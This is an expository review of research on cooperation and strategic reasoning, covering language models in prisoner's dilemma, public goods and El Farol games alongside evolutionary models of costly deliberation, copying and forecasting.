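Researchers can also compare deliberative and more intuitive play in language models. Reasoning models produce many intermediate steps before they answer, while conventional models usually answer directly. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, began with a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of four players has 100 points to keep or contribute to a shared project. Contributions are doubled and split equally among all four, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 from that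 contribution.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When told to work through five or six steps first, it contributed about 60% less often, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers. The table shows how many times out of 100 each one cooperated.

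| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma: without, with reasoning | Public goods game: without, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Every reasoning version cooperated less, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison used the same model with and without extended thinking, and cooperation differed by only 4 to 6 percentage points. The models in the other pairs may also differ in their training. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

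The instructions described one decision but left open whether the partners would interact again, so defection was not clearly the most profitable choice. Reasoning could have led the models to cooperate in case the partner returned, but it made most of these models cooperate less.

Reasoning also made o1 punish less often. When one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to penalise the taker in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. The effect of reasoning on punishment varied between games for the DeepSeek and Claude models.

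### Who gains in a mixed group?

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents, in different mixes of GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each mix. Groups with more o1 agents earned less. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. The maximum was 4,000 if these figures count only what a group gained beyond its starting points, which would fit the cooperation rates.

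In mixed groups, the reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o but lowered the group's total. Its lead follows from the rules. Every member receives the same share of the project, so in each round a player who keeps its points earns 100 more than one who contributes.

A more informative comparison is between o1's earnings and what a fourth GPT-4o agent would have earned in its place. In the first round, o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and GPT-4o about 95%, so o1 kept 75 more points on average. If o1 had contributed those points, it would have received half of them back from the project, so its gain was 37.5 points. But GPT-4o agents cooperated less after playing with o1. If each of its three partners reduces its cooperation by 25 percentage points, o1 loses 37.5 points per round, which cancels the gain.

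Beyond that point, o1 would still earn more than every partner in its group, but less than a GPT-4o agent would have earned in its place. If operators copied whichever model earned more across many randomly formed groups, o1 would then make up a smaller share of agents. Li and Shirado conclude that the decline in cooperation eventually reduces individual earnings too, but in their experiment, unlike in evolutionary tournaments, no model replaced another. They also deducted nothing for computation, although o1 averaged 26 seconds per answer and GPT-4o less than two.

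### Contributions, punishment and payoffs

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models could sustain cooperation through rewards and punishments. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute to a project that multiplied contributions by 1.6, and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A reward cost the giver one token and added one to the recipient's payoff, while a punishment cost one and removed three.

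Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did, including the tokens provided for rewards and punishments. Piedrahita and colleagues classified agents that contributed five tokens or fewer as free riders.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
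| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. But their payoffs overlapped, and GPT-4o-mini, a conventional model, earned less than three of the five reasoning configurations. Because each group contained only one model, the experiment could show that reasoning models earned less collectively, but not whether they would have gained at the expense of conventional models in mixed groups.

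Increasing o3-mini's reasoning effort raised its contributions but lowered its payoffs. Given their contributions, the high-effort agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round without punishment, but they earned 37.0. Punishment probably explains the difference, since each punishment destroys four tokens while a reward only moves one between agents. High-effort agents had a ratio of punishments to rewards of 0.88, compared with 0.22 at low effort. However, the results for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

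### Later experiments give a mixed picture

Studies from 2026 do not consistently reproduce the difference. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) measured how far models were from the best outcome for their group across several games. On average, reasoning versions were no further from it than non-reasoning versions, which the paper contrasts with Piedrahita and colleagues' result. Asking models to reason step by step also had no effect, but asking them to consider the other players' thinking brought them closer to the best group outcome. Larger models tended to be further from it.

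*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning capability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its Thinking version 26.5%, a much smaller difference than Li and Shirado found between the Gemini 2.0 models.

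Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 8.3% of Affonso's trials, compared with 96% in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. The experiments used different instructions and opponents, and Affonso's games lasted several rounds. Because the rates differ so much, it is risky to treat a cooperation rate from one experiment as a stable trait of the model.

Comparing one model at different effort settings avoids confusing the effects of reasoning with differences in training. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) did this with Gemini in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent received information about how similar its opponent was to itself. The pattern of cooperation was much the same at four levels of effort. The main difference was that behaviour changed sharply as similarity increased at high effort, but gradually at low effort.

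Models can also stop cooperating without explicit reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, instructed to answer without reasoning, cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma decisions when given one round of history but only 25% when given 80. Under the same conditions, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time at every history length, so any defector could exploit it.

Some failures to cooperate are hard to explain as rational self-interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything, yet OpenAI's o3 often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way but still did poorly because it made mistakes, so a bad group result does not show that the agents were selfish.

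Reasoning can interfere with coordination even when agents have no conflict of interest. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to coordinate without agreeing on a convention beforehand. More reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini do worse, because they became more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner shared it. In a comparison of three other models, including Claude Opus 5, more reasoning improved the results. Bear and colleagues' model does not predict the smaller models' decline, since its agents can misjudge which game they are in but not what convention a partner follows.

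*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that newer reasoning models distinguish better between games than older conventional models. De Melo and colleagues tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in the prisoner's dilemma and in a harmony game, where cooperating is always the most profitable choice. All three cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game, unlike the older models. De Melo and colleagues caution that the newer and older models differ in training, size and safety tuning as well as reasoning.

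In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma, some newer models kept cooperating to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round. Affonso found the same contrast over ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini's pattern resembles Bear and Rand's dual-process cooperator, which cooperates unless it discovers there will be no future rounds.

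This discovery may be worth little under the payoffs in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose two agents cooperate for nine rounds. Defecting in the tenth and last round raises an agent's total from 30 to 32 if its partner cooperates in that round, and from 27 to 28 if its partner defects. Defecting at the end therefore spreads if working out when to do it lowers an agent's total by less than 1 point over the whole game. If it lowers the total by more than 2, agents that keep cooperating do better.

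## Does predicting other agents repay its cost?

To know when a partner will stop cooperating, an agent has to predict the partner's choices, which may depend on what the partner predicts about the agent. Each further step of this reasoning takes effort. An agent can avoid that effort by copying others or inferring their conclusions from market prices, but only while someone else is still doing the reasoning.

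### Level-k reasoning

Economists often describe limited strategic reasoning in levels. A level-0 agent does no reasoning and, in the usual version, picks an action at random. A level-1 agent makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 agent makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) uses the travellers' dilemma as an example. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2.

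The best number against an opponent who picks at random is 196 (197 does equally well). A level-1 agent therefore names 196, a level-2 agent undercuts it with 195, and a level-3 agent names 194. A level-195 agent names 2, the number both agents name in the game's only equilibrium. Two level-195 agents receive 2 each, while two level-1 agents receive 196 each.

The value of one more step of reasoning depends on how many others have taken it. In a population at level 1, where everyone earns 196, a level-2 newcomer earns 197. Once everyone is at level 2 and earns 195, an agent at level 1 earns 193. The extra step therefore spreads when rare if the reasoning lowers an agent's payoff by less than 1 per game, and it persists once everyone uses it if the reduction is less than 2. Between 1 and 2, the population is bistable, so whichever level is already established persists.

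According to Mohlin, experiments usually show that most people reason at level 1 or 2 in an unfamiliar game, and that very few reason at level 3 or above. An evolutionary account would have to explain both why the average level is low and why people reason at different levels.

### Being right without working it out

Stahl gave an early explanation in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, a 1991 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1993. In his model, "dumb" players always take the same action, while "smart" players know the distribution of less smart players and anticipate their choices. Players at higher levels anticipate more of the population. Each type's share of the population follows a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

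In some games, repeatedly ruling out actions that no sensible player would choose leaves only one action, such as naming 2 in the travellers' dilemma. Stahl proved that in such games all the dumb players die out except those who happen to take that action. They survive indefinitely alongside the smart players because they behave identically.

This result assumes that thinking doesn't lower a player's payoff. If it does, even slightly, the dumb players who are right earn more than the smart players, and their share of the population keeps growing. Stahl also showed that when this reduction rises without limit at higher levels of reasoning, there is a highest level that can survive.

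Mohlin found that the outcome depends on the kind of game. In a coordination game, where players want to match each other, every level above 0 takes the same action, so reasoning further gives no advantage. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest a resource, and each does best by yielding to an aggressive opponent and being aggressive toward a yielding one. If level 1 is aggressive, level 2 yields, level 3 is aggressive, and so on. Both actions persist, but level 3 does the same thing as level 1, so the higher levels would disappear if thinking carried any penalty.

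The travellers' dilemma favours the deepest reasoners, because each number has a best reply slightly below it. Even this advantage disappears if agents can recognise less sophisticated opponents. Mohlin assumes that an agent sees the level of anyone below it, and that two agents of the same level play the equilibrium, so two level-2 agents both name 2 and receive 2 each. A level-1 agent doesn't recognise a level-2 opponent, so it names 196. The opponent knows that the level-1 agent will not undercut it, so it names 195. This leaves the level-1 agent with 193, far more than level-2 agents get from one another. If these are the only two levels, they coexist in nearly equal numbers.

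Mohlin acknowledges that the rule for opponents of equal level might seem arbitrary, but two alternative rules gave similar results. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), also concludes that lower and higher levels coexist under plausible conditions.

The main objection to Stahl's result is that a fixed action can be right only if the game stays the same. Stahl accepted that smart players would probably do better than his dumb players if the game varied. He replied that it would be unfair to prevent dumb players from recognising which game they were in. A rule could list an action for every game, and some rule would list the right action for each. But with ten games and five actions in each, there are almost ten million possible rules, so a population might well not contain the right one.

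Predicting other agents is most valuable when new games keep appearing, because experience with earlier games is then least useful. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012) argue in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* that agents who attribute beliefs and desires to others have a clear advantage over simpler types in these conditions. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) compare agents who model their opponents with agents who learn each game through repeated exposure, while the set of possible games keeps growing. An agent who understands what its opponent wants can use that knowledge in a game neither has played before.

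### Reasoning errors in the centipede game

Deeper reasoning can also fail because it creates more opportunities for error. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies this in the centipede game. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can either take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, and the player who takes gets 80% of it. If both players always pass in the six-step version, the first player gets 25.6 and the second gets 6.4.

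Level-0 agents here aim for the highest payoff in the game, rather than choosing at random, and don't consider what the other player will do. The table shows when agents of each level take, and what they earn on average if everyone reasons at that level and plays each role half the time.

| Level | First player takes at | Second player takes at | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Step 6 | 8.00 |
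| 1 | Step 5 | Step 6 | 4.00 |
| 2 | Step 5 | Step 4 | 2.00 |
| 3 | Step 3 | Step 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Step 3 | Step 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Step 1 | Step 2 | 0.25 |

If agents make no mistakes, each level can invade the one below it. A lone level-1 agent among level-0 agents earns 9.6 while the others earn 8.0, and a lone level-2 agent among level-1 agents earns 4.8 while the others earn 4.0. Selection would move the population up through the levels in the table, halving its average payoff at each step.

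Saponara and colleagues therefore let agents make a mistake at each step of reasoning with probability ε. Unbiased agents erred in either direction, negatively biased agents took too early, and positively biased agents took too late. Together with level 0 and always taking at once, this gave 17 strategies. In a population of 100, a randomly chosen agent compared itself with another and imitated it with a probability that rose with the other's payoff advantage. Occasionally, an agent switched to a random strategy.

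Positively biased level-1 agents did best when the error rate ε was 0.186, the value that best fitted an experiment at a Japanese university. In an analysis using the replicator equation, they coexisted with level-0 agents in a ratio of about 60 to 40.

| Payoff to | Against a biased level-1 reasoner | Against a non-reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Biased level-1 reasoner | 5.02 | 8.71 |
| Non-reasoner | 5.52 | 8.00 |

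Reasoners and non-reasoners each earn more than the other type when they are rare. Reasoners exploit non-reasoners by taking the pot one step before they would. But a reasoner playing second sometimes passes by mistake at the last step, which gives its opponent 25.6. A non-reasoner playing first always stays in long enough to benefit when this happens, so it averages 7.4 against reasoners, while a reasoner in the same role averages 6.6.

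With these payoffs, the two types coexist when the error rate is between roughly 14% and 33%. Below this range, reasoners take over because they rarely make the mistakes that non-reasoners rely on. Above it, reasoners make so many mistakes that non-reasoners take over. At the fitted error rate, the mixed population earns about 6.6 on average, less than the 8.0 it would earn if nobody reasoned.

Errors act like a penalty that grows with the depth of reasoning. At an error rate of 18.6%, an agent gets one step right 81% of the time but all of five steps right only 36% of the time. When Saponara and colleagues used a rate of about 6%, fitted to an American experiment, level 2 became the most common level under strong selection. An agent that reasoned completely and without error would take at once, but that strategy never invaded at either error rate.

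The coexistence result depends partly on the method of analysis. In a calculation for the population of 100, biased reasoners took over completely at the higher error rate when imitation responded strongly to payoffs. That calculation assumes that one strategy always replaces the other before a new one appears, so it cannot represent a lasting mixture. The agents also hold fixed beliefs about one another, regardless of which opponents they meet. An agent that learned how often its opponents passed by mistake could deliberately wait for those mistakes.

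The bias towards waiting is useful only when future gains are large. In a four-step game, the three kinds of reasoner were about equally common, while in an eight-step game the positively biased kind was the most common over a wider range of error rates. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) had already found that limited reasoning can evolve in this game if agents make mistakes and are tempted by higher future gains.

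Other models also favour limited depth of reasoning about others, even without penalising deeper reasoning. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that highly sophisticated agents lack the information needed to fully exploit less sophisticated ones, and that cooperation favours lower levels of sophistication. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* found that, in simulations of four competitive games, agents gained clear advantages from reasoning one or two steps about others' minds, but little more from a third.

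### Copying those who learn

An agent can avoid both the effort and the errors by using what others have worked out. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) modelled a population of learners, who find the right behaviour for themselves, and copiers, who take the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. A developer who trains a cheaper language model on a reasoning model's answers is copying in much the same way.

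The environment has two states, and each state has one right behaviour. An agent's fitness is w + b if its behaviour is right and w − b if it is wrong. In each generation, the environment is disturbed with probability u, after which either state is equally likely. Learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction c of the benefit, so their fitness is

f_D = w + b(1 − c).

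A copier's fitness depends on how old its information is. Let x be the share of learners. The copier gets information that is one generation old if it copies a learner, which happens with probability x. Otherwise, it copies another copier, who may have copied a learner or yet another copier. The information is τ generations old with probability x(1 − x)^(τ−1), and no disturbance has occurred since then with probability (1 − u)^τ. After a disturbance, the copied behaviour is right only half the time, so its expected benefit is zero. Adding up the possibilities gives

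f_H = w + bx(1 − u)/(x + u − xu).

This formula assumes copying itself doesn't reduce fitness. Suppose w = b = 1, learning uses up half the benefit, and the environment is disturbed in 20% of generations. Learners then have a fitness of 1.5, whatever the proportion of copiers.

| Share of learners | Fitness of copiers |
|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 25% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.29 |
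| Almost 0% | 1.00 |

The first copiers do very well because almost everyone they copy has just checked the environment. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy one another and their information gets older. They stop spreading when 25% of the population still learns, because their fitness then equals that of learners. In Rogers's own illustration, where disturbances are more frequent and learning uses up 90% of the benefit, learners stabilize at 44% of the population.

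At the stable mixture, the population's average fitness is 1.5, the same as if copying were impossible. It rises as copiers spread, reaching about 1.58 when they are half of the population, but selection then brings it back to 1.5. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox because people commonly assume that learning from others makes a population better off.

### Copying first and learning when it fails

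Rogers's agents are born as either learners or copiers, but *Rogers paradox a solution* points out that most organisms that can learn for themselves can also learn from others. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) therefore added an agent that copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory.

With the numbers above, a population of these critical learners always ends up with the right behaviour. The previous generation's behaviour is wrong only when a disturbance has changed the state, which happens 10% of the time. The agents lose 0.5 of fitness by learning only in those cases, so their average fitness is 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95, well above the learners' 1.5. A copier among them would keep the wrong behaviour 10% of the time and have a fitness of 1.8, so copiers cannot invade.

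This calculation assumes that an agent can check whether a behaviour works without losing fitness. If checking reduced its fitness by more than 0.15, copiers would do better and could spread. Some behaviours' faults also become clear only after the damage is done. For example, an agent might learn that a copied diet is out of date only by eating a poisonous plant.

Enquist and colleagues also allowed for inaccurate copying and unsuccessful learning, and found that critical learning always beats pure copying and typically beats pure learning. A population of critical learners can keep out both pure strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than learning. Where critical learning succeeds, all the agents keep the ability to deliberate but seldom use it. Counting how often they deliberate would then suggest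 that heuristics had won, though the population would do much worse without the ability.

### Optimisers, imitators and informed traders

Economists reached similar conclusions before Rogers. John Conlisk's *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators* (1980) compared people who pay to find the best action as it changes with people who avoid that cost by imitating. He concluded that optimisers need not drive out imitators, even in the long run.

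A simplified version shows how imitators gradually lose touch with the best action. Suppose the best action shifts by a random amount with variance v in each period. Optimisers find it at a cost of k, while imitators copy the previous period's average action and lose the square of their distance from the best one. If a share m of the population imitates, that average is itself partly out of date, because some of the agents behind it were imitating too. An imitator's expected loss is then

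v/(1 − m²).

An imitator loses v if nearly everyone optimises, 1.33v if half the population imitates, and 5.3v if 90% imitates. If optimisers lose 4v by optimising, imitators stop spreading when they make up 87% of the population, because both types then lose the same amount.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) applied the same logic to financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. A trader can pay c to learn something about an asset's return. Other traders pay nothing but infer what they can from the price, which moves when informed traders buy or sell. Random changes in supply also move the price, so the price reveals only part of the information.

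Let n be the variance of the part of the return that traders can learn, divided by the variance of the part they cannot. Let q be the fraction of the learnable variance that the price leaves unexplained, and let a measure traders' aversion to risk. Informed and uninformed traders do equally well when

q = (exp(2ac) − 1)/n.

With n = 1 and ac = 0.09, q is about 20%. If the price hides more than that, more traders buy the information and their trades make the price more revealing; if it hides less, some traders stop buying. If information became cheaper, so that ac = 0.01, the price would hide only 2%. The price never reveals everything, because then nobody could recover the cost of being informed.

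Without random changes in supply, no share of informed traders is stable. Even a few informed traders would make the price reveal everything, so paying for information would be pointless. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a trader who did pay would profit. The uninformed traders are heuristic agents only in that they do not buy information, since they draw the best possible inference from the price. Traders who followed a cruder rule would leave more profit for the informed.

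### How calm prices drive out the accurate forecast

In the models so far, the value of deliberation changes smoothly and the population can settle. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) describes a market where the population may never settle. Suppliers must decide how much to produce before they know the price. They can use a free naive forecast, which assumes that the last price will recur, or pay for an accurate one. The accurate forecast involves predicting other agents, because it has to take into account how much the naive suppliers will produce.

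Suppose suppliers produce 1.35 more units for each unit they expect the price to rise, while buyers purchase 0.5 fewer units for each unit it actually rises. If all suppliers forecast naively, a high price causes overproduction, which makes the next price low and then causes underproduction. Each deviation from the balanced price is 2.7 times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction. Suppliers with an accurate forecast dampen these swings because they produce less when they foresee a low price.

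A naive supplier loses 0.675 times the square of its forecasting error. If the accurate forecast costs 1, buying it raises profit only when the price changes by more than about 1.22 in one period. Suppliers compare the latest profits of the two methods, and the share who buy the forecast for the next period is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the forecast's profit advantage after its cost and a higher β means suppliers respond more sharply. The table starts close to the balanced price, with β = 5.

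| Period | Deviation from the balanced price | Advantage of the accurate forecast | Share buying it for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | about −1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.98 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.85 | 1.4% |
| 3 | −0.89 | 0.03 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.79 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 1.0% |

At the start, the last price is an excellent forecast of the next one, so hardly any suppliers pay for a more accurate forecast. Price swings grow because so few suppliers are using the accurate forecast, which would dampen them. By period 3, the price has moved so far that suppliers who rely on the last price lose slightly more than the accurate forecast costs. Over half the suppliers buy it for the next period, and the swings shrink. In period 5, the price is almost stable again, so the last price is a good enough forecast and suppliers stop paying for the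 accurate one.

In the next burst, the price reaches a deviation of 1.26 in period 8, and 99.9% of suppliers then buy the accurate forecast. This brings the price so close to balance that ten periods pass before the forecast is worth buying again. Brock and Hommes found that prices can become chaotic when suppliers switch readily between the two methods.

The market in this example cannot settle because the balanced price is stable only if at least 31% of suppliers buy the forecast. When the price is balanced, the forecast has no value, and only 0.7% buy it. If suppliers responded less sharply to differences in profit, with β below 0.78, enough of them would buy the forecast even when it was unprofitable, and the price would stay steady. Unlike the cycles caused by a slowly changing environment, these price swings need no long delay, because today's forecasts affect the next price.

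### When rarity does not protect deliberation

In these models of copying, trading and forecasting, heuristic agents benefit from the deliberation of others. As deliberators become rarer, copied behaviour goes out of date, prices carry less information and fluctuations grow. Deliberation therefore becomes more valuable, and it usually stops declining before it disappears. It can still disappear if even the only deliberator would lose more than it gains by deliberating.

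| Model | When deliberation disappears |
|---|---|
| Always the same game (Stahl) | Some agents already take the only sensible action, and thinking has any cost |
| Learners and copiers (Rogers) | The environment never changes, or learning uses up its whole benefit |
| Optimisers and imitators (simplified from Conlisk) | The best action varies around a fixed average, and optimising costs more than its variance |
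| Informed and uninformed traders (Grossman and Stiglitz) | exp(2ac) − 1 exceeds n, which means ac above 0.35 when n = 1 |
| Accurate and naive forecasters (Brock and Hommes) | Buyers respond to prices more strongly than suppliers do, so naive forecasts alone calm the market |

In the last case, a few suppliers would still buy the accurate forecast, but only because Brock and Hommes assume that some agents choose the less profitable method. Under the replicator equation, the share of suppliers buying the forecast would approach zero.

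Deliberators can also disappear because they are rare, as in the bistable models of food and cooperation. Learners in Rogers's model face less of this risk because they never need other learners nearby.

A small population can also lose its last deliberators by chance, as in Rand and colleagues' cycles. In the forecasting market, the loss does no lasting harm if any supplier can buy the forecast again next month. If the ability to forecast is inherited or takes years to acquire, there may be no forecasters left when the price starts to swing.

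## What does more reasoning do when agents share a limited capacity?

When agents share something of limited capacity, such as a road, a wireless channel or a group of chargers, each benefits from using it only if not too many others do so at the same time. Forecasts can therefore become wrong when too many agents act on them. In Brock and Hommes's market, by contrast, an accurate forecast stays accurate however many suppliers buy it.

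### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. According to *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the bar had Irish music every Thursday. People want to go unless it is crowded, and each decides independently. Suppose 100 people are interested and the bar is pleasant with up to 60. Any forecast that they all share and act on will be wrong. If they all expect 40 people to come, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody goes.

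People often avoid these extremes, though the evidence is mixed. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments from 1998 in which players decided whether to enter a market with limited capacity. The number of entrants came close to the efficient level, although individual choices were hard to predict. But Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, cite a 2007 experiment in which players' choices oscillated and often reached extremes.

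In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified El Farol into the minority game. An odd number of agents choose between two options, and those in the smaller group win. A strategy stops winning once it leads most agents to the same option.

Mori and Johnson calculate how similar reasoning increases swings in demand. Suppose each of N agents uses the resource with probability p. If they choose independently, the variance of total demand is Np(1 − p). If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

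Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If 100 people each independently go to the bar with probability 0.6, attendance typically varies by about 5 around an average of 60. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices, it varies by about 16.

Agents that reason alike may also share a bias. If they all underestimate demand, they all use the resource too often, and overload becomes common even if their choices fluctuate independently.

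### Simple strategies in the minority game

*Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces* (Li, Riolo and Savit, 1999) tested whether selection favours agents that use more information. A strategy in the game is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. The table has four rows if the agent remembers two rounds and 65,536 if it remembers 16, the most allowed. Each agent had two randomly filled tables and used whichever had predicted better so far.

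Li and colleagues ran about 140 experiments with populations of 101 to 801 agents. Each experiment lasted 300 to 1,800 generations of 20,000 rounds. After each generation, they ranked the agents by winnings and gave new strategies to half of those in the poorest 10%, 20% or 40%. The new strategies could have any memory length in some runs, while in others their memory had to be one round longer or shorter than before.

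Before selection began, agents with a memory of about six rounds earned the most, and those with the shortest memories did relatively poorly. Selection reversed this pattern. In populations of 401, agents with memories of up to six or seven rounds became richer and more numerous. Agents with longer memories earned only about as much as they would have by choosing at random, which Li and colleagues call the "too clever by half" phenomenon.

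Their explanation is that agents coordinate best when the number of situations their strategies distinguish is about a third of the number of agents, or about 134 for 401 agents. Strategies with memories of one to six rounds distinguish 126 situations in total, so agents with short memories can together come close to that number. An agent with a much longer memory distinguishes more situations than a population of this size can coordinate on.

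Selection also helped the population as a whole. If 401 agents chose at random, the size of each group would typically vary by about 10 from one round to the next. In the best evolved populations it varied by about 3, which left more agents on the winning side.

The result depends partly on how agents get new strategies. Li and colleagues note that a rule favouring long memories might lead to a population in which nearly all agents have the same, longer memory. Challet and Zhang had concluded that more memory is always an advantage. Li and colleagues accept the pair's simulations but think the conclusion generalises too far.

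Long memories carried no penalty in this game, so simple strategies did not win by saving computation or time. But all the agents, whatever their memory length, compared two random tables, and none deliberated in the sense of working out a choice. The experiment is therefore evidence that complex rules can lose to simple ones, and only indirect evidence about reasoning.

### Larger models and more overload

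Mori and Johnson tested language models in a small version of El Farol. In each round, each of three or four agents decided whether to request one unit from a system with a capacity, C, of one or two units. The agents knew the capacity and the size of their group, and saw total demand in the last five to ten rounds. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise, it scored −1. Each of the 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds.

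For comparison, Mori and Johnson use agents that request at random with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, each requests with probability 1/3. Nobody requests with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and exactly one agent does with probability 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27, so the probability of overload is the remaining 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and two units, each requests with probability 1/2. Exactly three agents request with probability 4/16 and all four with probability 1/16, so the probability of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

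In the runs with four agents and two units, smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not fully control this comparison. The runs also differed in how they added randomness to the agents' choices and in the personalities they assigned in the prompts. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three larger models sharing one unit, overload ranged from 25% when all the agents were "risk-averse" to 89% when all were "optimists", whose prompt encouraged them to expect an uncrowded bar. The gap between larger and smaller models is only 19 percentage points, so different mixtures of personalities could account for it. Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals for the two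 figures. The models also differ in age and training as well as size, and the experiment did not vary how much any one model reasoned.

Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. The paper groups agents by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models fall into a category whose members contributed to overload in 21% of rounds on average. But if overload occurs in 72.5% of rounds and at least three of the four agents cause it each time, those 20 agents must contribute in at least 54% of rounds on average. Even if the category's 23 other members never contributed, its average would be above 21%, so the two figures cannot both describe the same runs.

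### Was correlation to blame?

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronised the agents' requests, but synchronisation cannot fully explain the larger models' result. If four agents together request two units per round on average, they can exceed capacity in at most two thirds of rounds, however closely they synchronise. The larger models exceeded it in 72.5% of rounds, so they must have requested more than two units on average. Independent agents would exceed capacity equally often if each made a request in 74% of rounds.

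In the runs where all three agents had the same personality, their choices were weakly correlated. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity implies a typical correlation of about 0.06 between optimists and 0.14 between "contrarians". These agents overloaded the system mainly because they requested too often. Mori and Johnson caution that when every agent requests most of the time, their behaviour can be nearly identical even if the correlations are low.

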